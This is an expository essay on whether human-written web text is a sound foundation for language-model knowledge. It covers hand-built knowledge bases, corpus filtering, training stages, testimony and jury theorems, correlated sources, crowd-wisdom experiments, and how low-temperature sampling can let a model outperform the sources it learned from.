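# Human Knowledge as a Foundation for Machine Intelligence: Source Quality, Consensus and Training on Generated Data

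## How language models come to rest on human writing

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in any stretch of text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text, most of which people wrote for one another and put on the web. Most of the information the model can provide about chemistry, law or horses comes from that text. The corpus contains trillions of words, too many for anyone to check every sentence for truth. Researchers disagree about whether such a collection is a sound basis for a machine's knowledge. The disagreement is older than today's models. In the 1980s, one group considered having machines learn from text, judged it hopeless for the time being, and began to write the knowledge in by hand.

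### Knowledge entered by hand

That project was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms covering some 100,000 concepts, which had taken a person-century of work. For example, a person has to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat wanted such facts written out because people leave them out of books, since every reader already knows them, so text seemed a poor place to look. He also thought a machine needed them before it could read at all. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases, whereas a few facts about police and demonstrators made them trivial.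 He expected the million axioms to give the system enough knowledge to start gathering the rest by reading from the mid-1990s.

The work was slow because staff had to find and enter each fact by hand. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the procedure. An employee took a random piece of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. A sentence about leading a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet" yields the facts that horses have heads and barns do not. The employee then generalised the fact as far as it would go (animals have heads), wrote it in formal logic, checked it for clashes with existing entries, and filed it under the contexts in which it holds. After four decades and 2,000 person-years of work, Cyc held tens of millions of such assertions. Larger teams generally got less done in total.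 *Obituary for Cyc* (Liu, 2025) puts the cost at $200 million and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came.

From 2000, Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, invited anyone on the internet to type in everyday facts as plain English sentences. More than 15,000 people contributed over a million of them. The project was far cheaper than Cyc, but its data was much messier. In one evaluation, about a fifth of the volunteers' test sentences were discarded as nonstandard or garbage.

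Vanderwende (2005), in *Volunteers Created the Web*, reported that figure and challenged the assumption behind both projects, arguing that common sense does appear in ordinary writing, typically where a writer mentions an exception to it. "A bat is the only mammal that can truly fly" implies that most mammals do not fly, and a remark that a burn luckily left no scar implies that burns can leave scars. On this view, people who wrote web pages were already volunteers, without intending it. Vanderwende's program used hand-made grammatical patterns to extract such statements, and a judge rated them 4.83 out of 5 for truth, against 4.28 for the volunteers' sentences. The comparison favors the program, since there was a single judge and the source text was two dictionaries, which lexicographers write to be true. The statements were also less general than the volunteers' (2.4 against 3.26). Still,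 the idea of drawing common sense from ordinary writing prevailed.

### Knowledge learned from text

The best-known case for learning from large amounts of raw human text is *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by three researchers at Google (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009). They compared the Brown Corpus, a million carefully annotated English words, with a trillion words that Google had taken from unfiltered web pages in 2006. The web collection was full of broken sentences and misspellings, but it was a million times larger. They judged that its size outweighed its defects, because a collection that large includes even very rare things that people say. In speech recognition and machine translation, they noted, simple models with a lot of data kept beating elaborate models with less. Examples for these tasks already existed, since people transcribe and translate for their own reasons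 every day. There was no such free supply of formally encoded knowledge. One project spent $10,000 per page encoding a chemistry textbook in logic, at a time when the web had about a trillion pages.

Halevy and colleagues made their argument about language tasks, and the defects they named were mostly errors of form, such as misspellings. Misspellings are harmless in a large body of text because people misspell words in many different ways and usually spell them correctly. This reasoning does not extend to a false belief that thousands of people repeat, because they all make the same error. Halevy and colleagues did discuss mistaken premises and people who lie, but as a difficulty for systems of formal inference. They did not show that word counts from the open web handle popular falsehoods any better.

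Lenat's claim that statistics do not resolve such puzzles was shown to be wrong within ten years. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, consists of paired sentences like the one about the police, where changing a word or two changes what the pronoun refers to. Guessing scores 50%. In *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning* (2018), the systems that drew on annotated knowledge bases scored 52% to 53%, and a group of ten models trained only on plain text scored 61.5%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), by Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, reports that several systems had passed 90% by 2019. Those later systems had extra training on puzzles of this type, so their scores are not a pure measure of what text alone supplies.

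*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's ideas also failed to spread partly because the system was closed. When the field moved on, it gave up a system whose staff checked each axiom before adding it, and which can list every fact and rule behind an answer, with its origin. A language model does not normally provide such a list. Lenat and Marcus complained that developers train these models to be "*plausible*, but not necessarily *correct*", and wanted future systems to combine the two approaches.

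### From web archive to finished model

A developer today usually begins with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discards most of it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports how much of a sample of 670 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) remained after standard filters were applied. Keeping only English left 28.2%. Requiring at least two occurrences of words such as "the" and "of", a crude sign of real prose, left 50.4%. A fuller set of such rules left 13%. Removing duplicates and then filtering with a program that scores documents for quality reduced that to 2.1%. These steps select text that resembles good text, without checking whether its statements are true.

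*MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draws on three widely used open corpora and notes that all three derive from Common Crawl. Removing duplicates across the whole collection cut 11.6% of the tokens, most of them from overlap between corpora derived from Common Crawl. A developer who combines corpora with different names without removing duplicates may therefore be collecting the same pages several times, and agreement between the copies is not evidence that they are correct.

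The text that remains after filtering goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict each next token of the corpus. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model with a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, including web pages collected up to October 2025. Its developers also used adapted language models to filter text, so earlier models helped choose what the new one was trained on.

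Few developers publish the whole recipe. The Allen Institute for AI does, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, set out each stage for a family of mid-sized models:

| Stage | Material | What the model learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, largely web pages and other documents | To predict the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, chosen for mathematics, code and general knowledge | The same task, on richer material |
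| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including long scientific documents | To use information from far back in a text |
| Supervised finetuning | Example answers, some of them written by models | To respond to requests and reason in steps |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | To favour the better kind |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems, many with answers that a program can check | To produce answers that earn a reward |

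For the larger model, the first three stages took about 47 of the 56 days of training and testing. The later stages took much less time, but they change what the model is rewarded for. Many developers have people rate the model's answers and train it towards those that score well. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) refers to tens of thousands of employees doing this work. Ratings add new human judgement, but a rater who does not know the answer may prefer a fluent mistake. Checkable tasks avoid that weakness because the reward comes from a verifier, a check of correctness that does not depend on what most sources say. For example, a verifier can test whether a program works. Verifiers work well for code and mathematics, but nothing comparable exists for most questions in history, medicine or politics.

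### What prediction rewards

Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty for its next-token predictions across the corpus. The penalty for each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and rises steeply as *p* approaches zero.

The training objective rewards a language model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose that the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a hundred times in a corpus, in otherwise similar settings, and that seventy writers continued correctly with "Canberra" and thirty incorrectly with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 30% has an average loss of 0.61 on these sentences. A model that gives Canberra 99% and Sydney 1% is much closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss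 is 1.39, more than twice as high, because it gave only 1% to a word that thirty writers used. If the proportions were reversed, a model that gave Sydney 70% would have the lowest loss.

Real losses are higher than in this toy case because most sentences can continue in many ways. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 10.8. The best model trained on their unfiltered sample reached 3.37, which is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among 29 tokens.

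Learning to predict text can also teach a model which kinds of text are accurate, because the model bases each prediction on everything that came before it in the text. A careless forum post is more likely than an atlas to name Sydney as Australia's capital, so a model can reduce its total loss by giving Canberra a probability of nearly 100% in the atlas and a lower one in the forum post. How far this goes in practice is an empirical question.

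### What "reliable" could mean

The claim that human writing is a reliable foundation can mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another.

The simplest claim about the human writing used to train language models is that most of it is true. This is a claim about the sources, so a patient enough auditor could test it without training a model.

Whether a learner can recover the truth from text depends much more on how the errors are distributed than on how many there are. If only 10% of writers name the right capital of some country and the other 90% are spread evenly over twenty wrong cities, each wrong city gets 4.5%, so a learner can still identify the right answer as the most common one. Conversely, a corpus in which 99% of sentences are true may still contain one question on which every source repeats the same mistake, and a learner with only the text has no way to find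 the right answer to that question.

The remaining claim is that the text stays sound as models add to it. The Common Crawl material that Mohri and colleagues sampled stops before 2023. The web pages used for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* run to almost three years after the release of ChatGPT, and during that time anyone could publish a model's output as a web page. Developers also deliberately train on generated data, which is text that a model produced, as the Olmo team did with some of its example answers. A corpus that is reliable in the other two ways today could become unreliable after a few rounds of models training on model output.

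### Four views of the foundation

The optimistic view is that scale and diversity cancel out errors in the training data. It goes back to Halevy and colleagues, and Mohri and colleagues recently gave it a strong form. They found that, with enough computing power, models trained on unfiltered web text predict text better than models trained on filtered versions. They granted that false material that looks exactly like good material could do harm, but said they did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl. Their main measure was loss on other text, so the finding bears more directly on how well models predict text than on how truthful they are.

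In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) challenged earlier optimism about large corpora, arguing that size does not guarantee diversity. People who write a great deal online are not representative of humanity, and a larger scrape mostly adds more writing from the same groups. If this is right, a bigger corpus can reinforce a bias instead of diluting it.

Farrell and colleagues set aside the question of whether a model knows anything. They classed large models with writing, print and libraries as cultural technologies, which give people access to what others have already worked out. Shalizi, one of the four authors, explained in an April 2025 blog post that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass between minds. The four wrote that such a model has "no conception of truth and falsity" and reproduces the probabilities of text most accurately where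 examples are common. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) added that models achieve good average performance by doing worse in rare situations, and may give no sign that they have entered one. If this view is right, models should be dependable on what many people have written down and weak on anything new. The view fits less well with the last row of the Olmo recipe, where the reward depends on a checked result and no longer on resemblance to a text.

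Proponents of the fourth view place their hopes in that row. They see human text as a starting point that a model outgrows. In their view, human text makes a model capable enough to attempt hard problems, and the model then improves by training on answers that a verifier or an experiment confirms. Lenat had much the same plan for Cyc. According to Liu, he expected that once the system had enough hand-written facts, it would read for itself and run its own scientific experiments.

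## When agreement among people is evidence of truth

Very few people have measured the distance to the Moon or seen a virus. The rest believe what others have told them. Philosophers use the word testimony for anything one person tells another, in speech or writing. Since the eighteenth century they have argued about what entitles someone to believe it. Most of a training corpus is testimony, so their arguments apply to it too, though applying them is harder because a corpus often doesn't show who is speaking.

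### Trusting a speaker, known or unknown

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the two main positions on testimony to David Hume and Thomas Reid. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not rest on testimony. For example, someone might believe a friend's report of a match because the friend's past reports proved right. Anti-reductionists, who follow Reid, hold that people may believe what they hear unless they have a specific reason for doubt, much as they trust their eyes without testing them. Reid thought that humans are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe others, and that they have some sense of when not to believe them.

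Both positions have trouble with ordinary cases. Reductionists have trouble explaining how a three-year-old learns a great deal from parents whose reliability the child has had no chance to check. They also face a regress, because anyone checking whether people generally tell the truth about history or medicine has to rely on other people. Anti-reductionists have to explain what is wrong with believing an anonymous blogger about whom the reader knows nothing.

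A typical source in a corpus is more like the anonymous blogger than the friend. An earlier version of the encyclopedia's entry uses "null setting" to mean a situation in which the hearer has no special knowledge of the speaker, and concedes that everyday examples are hard to find. Even a stranger who gives directions soon shows whether he is a local. Text that has lost its source comes close to a null setting. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025), which is about combining several answers from one model, notes that readers can judge a book by its author, publisher and citations, but that a model's answer comes with none of these. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, attributes part of this loss to training. A model trained on text tends to keep the general pattern of what people report better than it keeps the names, quotations and identifiers that a reader would need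 to check a report.

By Hume's standard, a learner that considered each sentence of such a corpus on its own would have little reason to believe any of it. The style of a text still gives some evidence about its source, but a confident mistake can be written in the style of an atlas. Reid's standard is more generous, since it permits belief until there is a reason for doubt. On the web, though, there is often a reason for doubt because another page contradicts the first, and trusting both by default does not help the learner choose between them.

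Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues for a "collective epistemology", in which knowledge is justified across a whole community rather than by a single speaker, because nobody can check everything. A structural engineer relies on equations that others proved, and a commuter crossing a bridge relies on the engineer. Specialists work through the reasons in their own field, and everyone else depends on them while keeping watch on whether they do it properly. On this account, a language model transmits what people have already reasoned out but has no access to the reasons, so its output is only as good as its data.

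This is a reasonable account of structural engineering, where a wrong equation can bring down a bridge and people then correct the equation. It is less convincing for subjects in which mistakes have no consequences for the writer. Reynolds points out that a large body of propaganda can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature, although its writers revised it to please an audience or a party and never to fit the facts. Hila's argument depends on the corrections having been made to fit the facts, and the text alone may not show whether they were.

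A corpus does have a great many speakers. Robin Hill, a computer scientist and philosopher, tentatively suggested in Communications of the ACM that the consensus of all the contributors could justify a chatbot's answer, since it is hard to see what else could. Hill added that what a lot of people say is useful subject to their coherence and diversity, a qualification mathematicians have studied since at least the 1780s.

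### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose that an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a question with two possible answers, that each person is right with probability *p*, and that their votes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

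Here *k* is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of cases and exactly two are right in 43.2%, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such voters is right about 75% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows.

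The theorem requires voters to be competent and independent. Competence means that each voter is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right in about 25% of cases with 11 voters and about 2% with 101, so a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Independence means that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely.

People's judgments are independent less often than they may seem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann warn against assuming that votes are independent just because the voters did not influence one another. A secret ballot prevents influence, but two jurors who heard the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake. Shared evidence, language or methods have this effect, and so does a hot courtroom. Similarly, two people who have never met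 may write the same false sentence because they used the same textbook.

Treating each set of shared circumstances separately can restore independence in theory. Among jurors who all heard the same lying witness, the remaining differences between their votes may well be independent. But if the liar was convincing, those jurors probably fail the competence condition, because they are wrong more often than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the two conditions almost never hold together in realistic cases.

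Suppose that 20% of questions carry a misleading cue, such as a famous city that is not the capital, and that each person has a 40% chance of being right on those and a 70% chance on the rest. Average competence is then 64%, well above half. A very large crowd will be right on practically all the ordinary questions and wrong on practically all the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80%. A crowd of 31 does slightly better, at about 82%, because a small group sometimes gets a misleading question right by luck. In general, according to Dietrich and Spiekermann, the accuracy of a huge crowd approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances favour the truth, plus half of those in which they favour neither answer.

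A developer who looked only at average accuracy would miss this. Adding more people of the same kind would only make the wrong answers to the misleading questions look better supported.

### How much a thousand sources are worth

Many questions have a number for an answer, and there the natural way to combine opinions is to average them. Dependence between sources has a simple price in this case. Let *v* be the variance of a single estimate, which measures how widely such estimates scatter, and let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. A correlation of 0 means that one error gives no hint of the other, and a correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. The average of *n* estimates then has a variance of v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. If the errors were independent, it would be v/n. Asking how many independent estimates would give the same variance yields the effective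 number of sources:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A thousand sources whose errors have a correlation of r = 0.1 are worth 1,000/100.9, or about 10 independent ones. A million are also worth about 10, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) established the general result that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and reported that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

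The formula covers only the scatter among estimates. If everyone overestimates by the same 50 kilograms, the average is also 50 kilograms too high, however many people take part. *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour* (2015) shows that averaging improves on the typical individual only when some estimates are too high and others too low.

Reports can be partly independent of each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how much such reports are worth in a simple case where three reports, each 65% reliable, come from one source and agree. If their errors are independent, they count as three reports. Together they are worth 1.70 independent reports if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if they are exact copies. Counting each source only once is therefore correct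 for exact copies, but it discards evidence from people who partly checked for themselves.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies voters who each copy an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise judge for themselves. If the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of that probability, because two voters share the leader's mistake only when both copy it. Voters therefore need to copy the leader only about 32% of the time to produce a correlation of 0.1.

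*The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) points out that the effective number of independent opinions can be badly misleading for a vote. Suppose a very large crowd chooses between two answers, and each person alone would be right 60% of the time. If everyone independently copies the leader 32% of the time, about 73% of the crowd votes correctly when the leader is right, but only 41% does when the leader is wrong. The majority always sides with the leader, so it is right 60% of the time, no better than one person. Suppose instead that the whole crowd copies one person on a tenth of the questions and nobody copies on the rest. The correlation between any two votes is about 0.1 in both cases, but the majority is now right 96% of the time. How far to trust a consensus therefore depends on how the copying happened as well as how much of it there was.

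Small amounts of copying can be harmless in a large enough crowd. Suppose some voters copy a leader, while those who judge alone pick the right answer more often than any wrong one by a margin of 30 percentage points. When the leader is wrong, the copiers all add to one wrong answer, but the other votes still favour the right one. By Karge's condition, the right answer wins in a large enough crowd, even if the leader is always wrong, as long as the share of copying is below the margin divided by one plus the margin, which here is 23%. With 100 voters, five possible answers, 10% copying and a leader who is right half the time, the formula guarantees only a 48% chance of the right result. With 1,000 voters, it guarantees practically 100%. Above 23% copying, it gives no such guarantee, however large the crowd.

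### Followers who add no evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers the same problem for a reader who has to decide which experts to believe. *Experts* describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers should not make the guru's opinion any more credible. Similarly, a rumour does not become more likely to be true when a fourth person repeats it, if all four only passed on what they heard.

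Goldman backed this with a calculation. Suppose a person, X, believes a claim. The strength of X's belief as evidence is the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. If these probabilities are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and a reader who started at even odds should now think the claim 80% likely. When a second person, Y, agrees, the reader multiplies this ratio by a second one, which is the probability that Y agrees with X when the claim is true, divided by the probability that Y agrees with X when it is false. If Y judges independently and is as reliable as X, the second ratio is also 4, and the claim becomes 94% likely. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities are 100%, the second ratio is 1, and the claim stays at 80%.

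Goldman also found that Y adds no evidence even when Y repeats only 40% of X's claims, as long as that rate is the same for true claims and false ones. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would have been less likely to agree had X been wrong. A second scientist who hears X's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees does add evidence, even though the opinion came from X. If this scientist would endorse 90% of X's true claims and 45% of the false ones, the ratio is 2, and agreement raises the claim's probability from 80% to 89%.

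The philosopher John Pollock objected that a reader who knows of no connection between two experts may treat them as independent until something suggests otherwise, and so can simply count how many experts agree. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field very often learned from the same third person, so independence is a poor starting assumption. Goldman's reply seems stronger for a web corpus, because many writers consult the same few encyclopedias, news agencies and textbooks, usually without saying so.

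Coady (2006) argued in *When experts disagree* that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement clearly can carry information in at least one kind of case. Goldman's calculation begins with a Y who is already known to follow X, but people also choose whom to follow. If a careful patient has compared ten doctors and now accepts everything one of them says, the choice is some evidence for that doctor's opinions, even though the patient has no independent view of medicine. The calculation is correct for a follower whose loyalty has nothing to do with the leader's merits, but it understates the value of agreement when followers are good at picking leaders.

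The same reasoning applies to copied text. Automatic copies add no evidence that a claim is true, but a copy does add evidence if an editor checked the page before copying it. So does a claim's survival, if it survived because readers complained about its false competitors. When developers remove duplicates, they eliminate automatic copies but leave paraphrases. They can also delete the copy an editor checked, because it looks the same as an automatic one.

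*Value of Independence Between Experts* suggests that a group with a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept a false hypothesis, because it is more likely to include someone who can notice the error. On that view, ten authors trained in different methods are a better check than ten who only avoided talking to one another.

### Guesses made alone and guesses made together

The classic example of an accurate crowd comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess how much an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed 787 of the cards. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Individuals did worse, though not dramatically. In Galton's table, half of the guesses lie between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis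 Galton's Forecasting Competition*, corrected some errors in the data and found that the mean guess matched the true weight exactly.

The exact match was partly luck, and the entrants were not ordinary members of the public. Galton had compared them to voters in an election, but Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied that the great majority were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle and judged such weights for a living. The competition also suited averaging because each entrant had a reason to be accurate, could see the animal and wrote down a private guess, and because errors fell on both sides of the truth. It is good evidence that averaging works under these conditions, but it does not show what happens when people can see one another's answers.

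Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested that in *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. The students answered six questions about Switzerland, such as its population density and the number of murders in a year, and estimated each answer five times. They earned money for coming close. Between rounds, they saw nothing on some questions, the average of the group's previous estimates on others, and every member's estimate on the rest.

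The choice of average mattered even for the first, private guesses. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre. The median guess was 130, but the mean was 2,644 because a few people guessed enormous numbers. Once students could see the other estimates, their own moved much closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. In some cases the range narrowed so far that the truth was near its edge or outside it. The students nevertheless became more confident after their estimates converged.

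The groups were small, the participants came from one university, and hardly anyone had real expertise on the questions. In a group with a few well-informed members, seeing other people's answers could do more good. Still, the result undermines the common inference that twelve people who give similar estimates probably know the answer. In this experiment, much of the similarity came from the participants having seen one another's guesses. Most people who write for the web have read what others wrote on the subject before adding to it, which makes them more like the students in the later rounds than like the visitors at Plymouth. The closeness of their answers is therefore weaker evidence that they are right.

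### When the minority knows better

All these ways of combining opinions select the answer with the most support. *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can identify a correct answer even when most people reject it. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of other people will give each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

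One of their examples is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to say yes, because they know how common the mistake is. Nearly everyone therefore overestimates the share of yes answers. The correct answer, "no", is more common than people predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

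To see why this works, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital and 90% would if it were, and that people know these figures but are unsure which case they are in. Each person will predict a share between 60% and 90%, depending on how likely they think each case is. If the city is not the capital, the real share of 60% is below the average prediction, so "no" does better than expected. If it is the capital, the real share of 90% is above the average prediction, so "yes" does better than expected. The method gives the right answer in both cases, even though the majority is wrong in the first. It therefore doesn't need most voters to be right, as Condorcet's argument did, but only that more people say yes when yes is true than when it is false, and that people have a fair idea of how others will answer.

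Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups of students judged statements about the capitals of the fifty US states, another group answered 80 general-knowledge questions, dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and students each estimated the prices of 90 artworks. With one extra question, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. Most of the errors remained because people do not reason as neatly as the proof assumes, and on some items too few of them know anything relevant.

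A corpus supplies something like the votes but not the predictions. Someone who writes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania rarely adds an estimate of how many readers would agree. Writers sometimes note that a mistaken belief is widespread, which helps a learner for much the same reason the predictions would. But these remarks come almost entirely from people who think the majority is wrong, including cranks, whereas the method needs a prediction from everyone. It also needs one answer per person, and on the web a single enthusiast may write hundreds of pages while most people who know the answer write nothing. To collect the missing predictions, a developer would have to ask people about each question.

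Even a full set of predictions would not help if nobody's answer to the question depended on the truth. Suppose the same misleading evidence had reached everyone, including experts, so that 60% would say yes whether or not yes was correct. People who knew this would predict 60%, so neither answer would be surprisingly popular.

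## What a model can extract from sources that disagree

Without people's predictions of one another's answers, a model has only the answers and the text around them to work with. As in the Canberra example, a perfect predictor gives each answer a probability equal to the share of writers who give it. If it samples from those probabilities, it is as accurate as a writer picked at random. After training, a developer can make it choose the most common answer more often by lowering the temperature, which requires no new text.

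### Lowering the temperature

The temperature, T, controls how varied a model's choices are. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 1 nothing changes. Suppose writers give only two answers to a question, and 60% of them give the true one. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling the true answer has a probability of 69%. At T = 0.1 the power is 10, and the true answer has a probability of 98%.

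If only 30% of writers give the true answer, lowering the temperature makes the model less likely to give it. By the same calculation, the probability of the true answer falls to 16% at T = 0.5 and to about 0.02% at T = 0.1.

The true answer only needs to be the most common one, not the majority. Suppose it still has 30%, but the other 70% is split among fourteen wrong answers with 5% each. At T = 0.5 the true answer rises to 72%, and at T = 0.1 it is practically certain. A low temperature removes scattered errors but reinforces common ones. It works like a vote among the writers, and shared mistakes undermine it as they undermine the majority in Condorcet's jury theorem.

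Shared errors also weaken majority votes among trained models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, whereas the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A vote can score lower than the best model simply because weaker models outnumber it, so the 87% figure is more direct evidence of shared error.

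### Outplaying every player in the data

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can outperform every source it learned from. It considers an ideal learner with unlimited data and assumes that every source is equally likely to answer any given question. At T = 1, such a model cannot beat its best source, because its average score is the average of the sources' scores. The paper proves that the model can beat its best source at some low temperature if and only if always choosing the most probable answer would beat that source. Its formula for temperature differs slightly from the one above, but both amount to choosing the most probable answer as T approaches zero.

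In one case, the sources know different things. Suppose that three writers each know a different third of the subjects and guess among ten possible answers on the rest. Each is right 40% of the time. On any question, one writer knows the answer and two guess, so the right answer gets 40% of the probability and each of the nine wrong ones gets 6.7%. The right answer is the most probable on every question, so a model at a very low temperature is always right. But if the two writers who don't know the answer share a misconception instead of guessing, the wrong answer gets 67% on every question. The model is then always wrong, although each writer is right a third of the time.

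Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained small models to predict the text of game records, using about a billion games from the website Lichess. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three different levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared.

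Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players mostly make reasonable moves and blunder in different positions. A low temperature removes blunders that few other players would make in the same position.

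The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sources were not diverse enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but players rated 1500 share their remaining weaknesses, so they do not resemble 2000 players who make random mistakes. In common positions, the players' moves did vary less at each higher cutoff. This supports the explanation only to a limited degree, because there were only three cutoffs and most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size, playing without a board, cannot get far beyond 1500 whatever games it learns from. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

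### Sources who write about what they know

The assumption that every source is equally likely to answer a question is unrealistic. Lawyers, for example, write more about law than other people do. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that a model trained on two sources can outperform both only if the sources tend to write more on the questions they answer better.

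Suppose one lawyer understands a point of law and nine other people share a misconception about it. If each writes one page, the right answer appears on 10% of the pages and a low temperature eliminates it. If the lawyer writes twenty pages and the others write one each, the right answer appears on 20 of 29 pages, or 69%, and a low temperature selects it. Expert knowledge can therefore outweigh a shared error, but only if the experts write more, which is a demanding condition given how unevenly people write for the web.

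Abreu and colleagues tested these ideas in an invented world, so the model could not already know the facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places, including their own mistakes. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did little better than a single expert. In another experiment, each expert specialized in a subject and wrote more about it. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, provided there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own subjects.

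The model could also combine facts known to different experts. For example, one person may write that a singer was born in a certain town, and another that the town is in a certain country, without either knowing the singer's country of birth. A larger model answered such questions correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple method based on how often words occurred together. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it was right more than 60% of the time. The correct answers were not in the training text, which matters for the debate over whether models only average their sources.

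A learner that knows who wrote what can also estimate how good each source is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) did this for robot control, grid puzzles and chess in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their program learned from several demonstrators while estimating how skilled each one was in each situation, and it could outperform the best of them. A language model often doesn't know who wrote a document and would have to judge its reliability from the document itself.

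### Reliable and unreliable documents

A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also claim that the Earth is flat. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, call this pattern the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If the hypothesis is right, a model can predict text better by keeping track of whether the current document is truthful. It could learn to do this from prediction alone, without anyone labeling documents as true or false.

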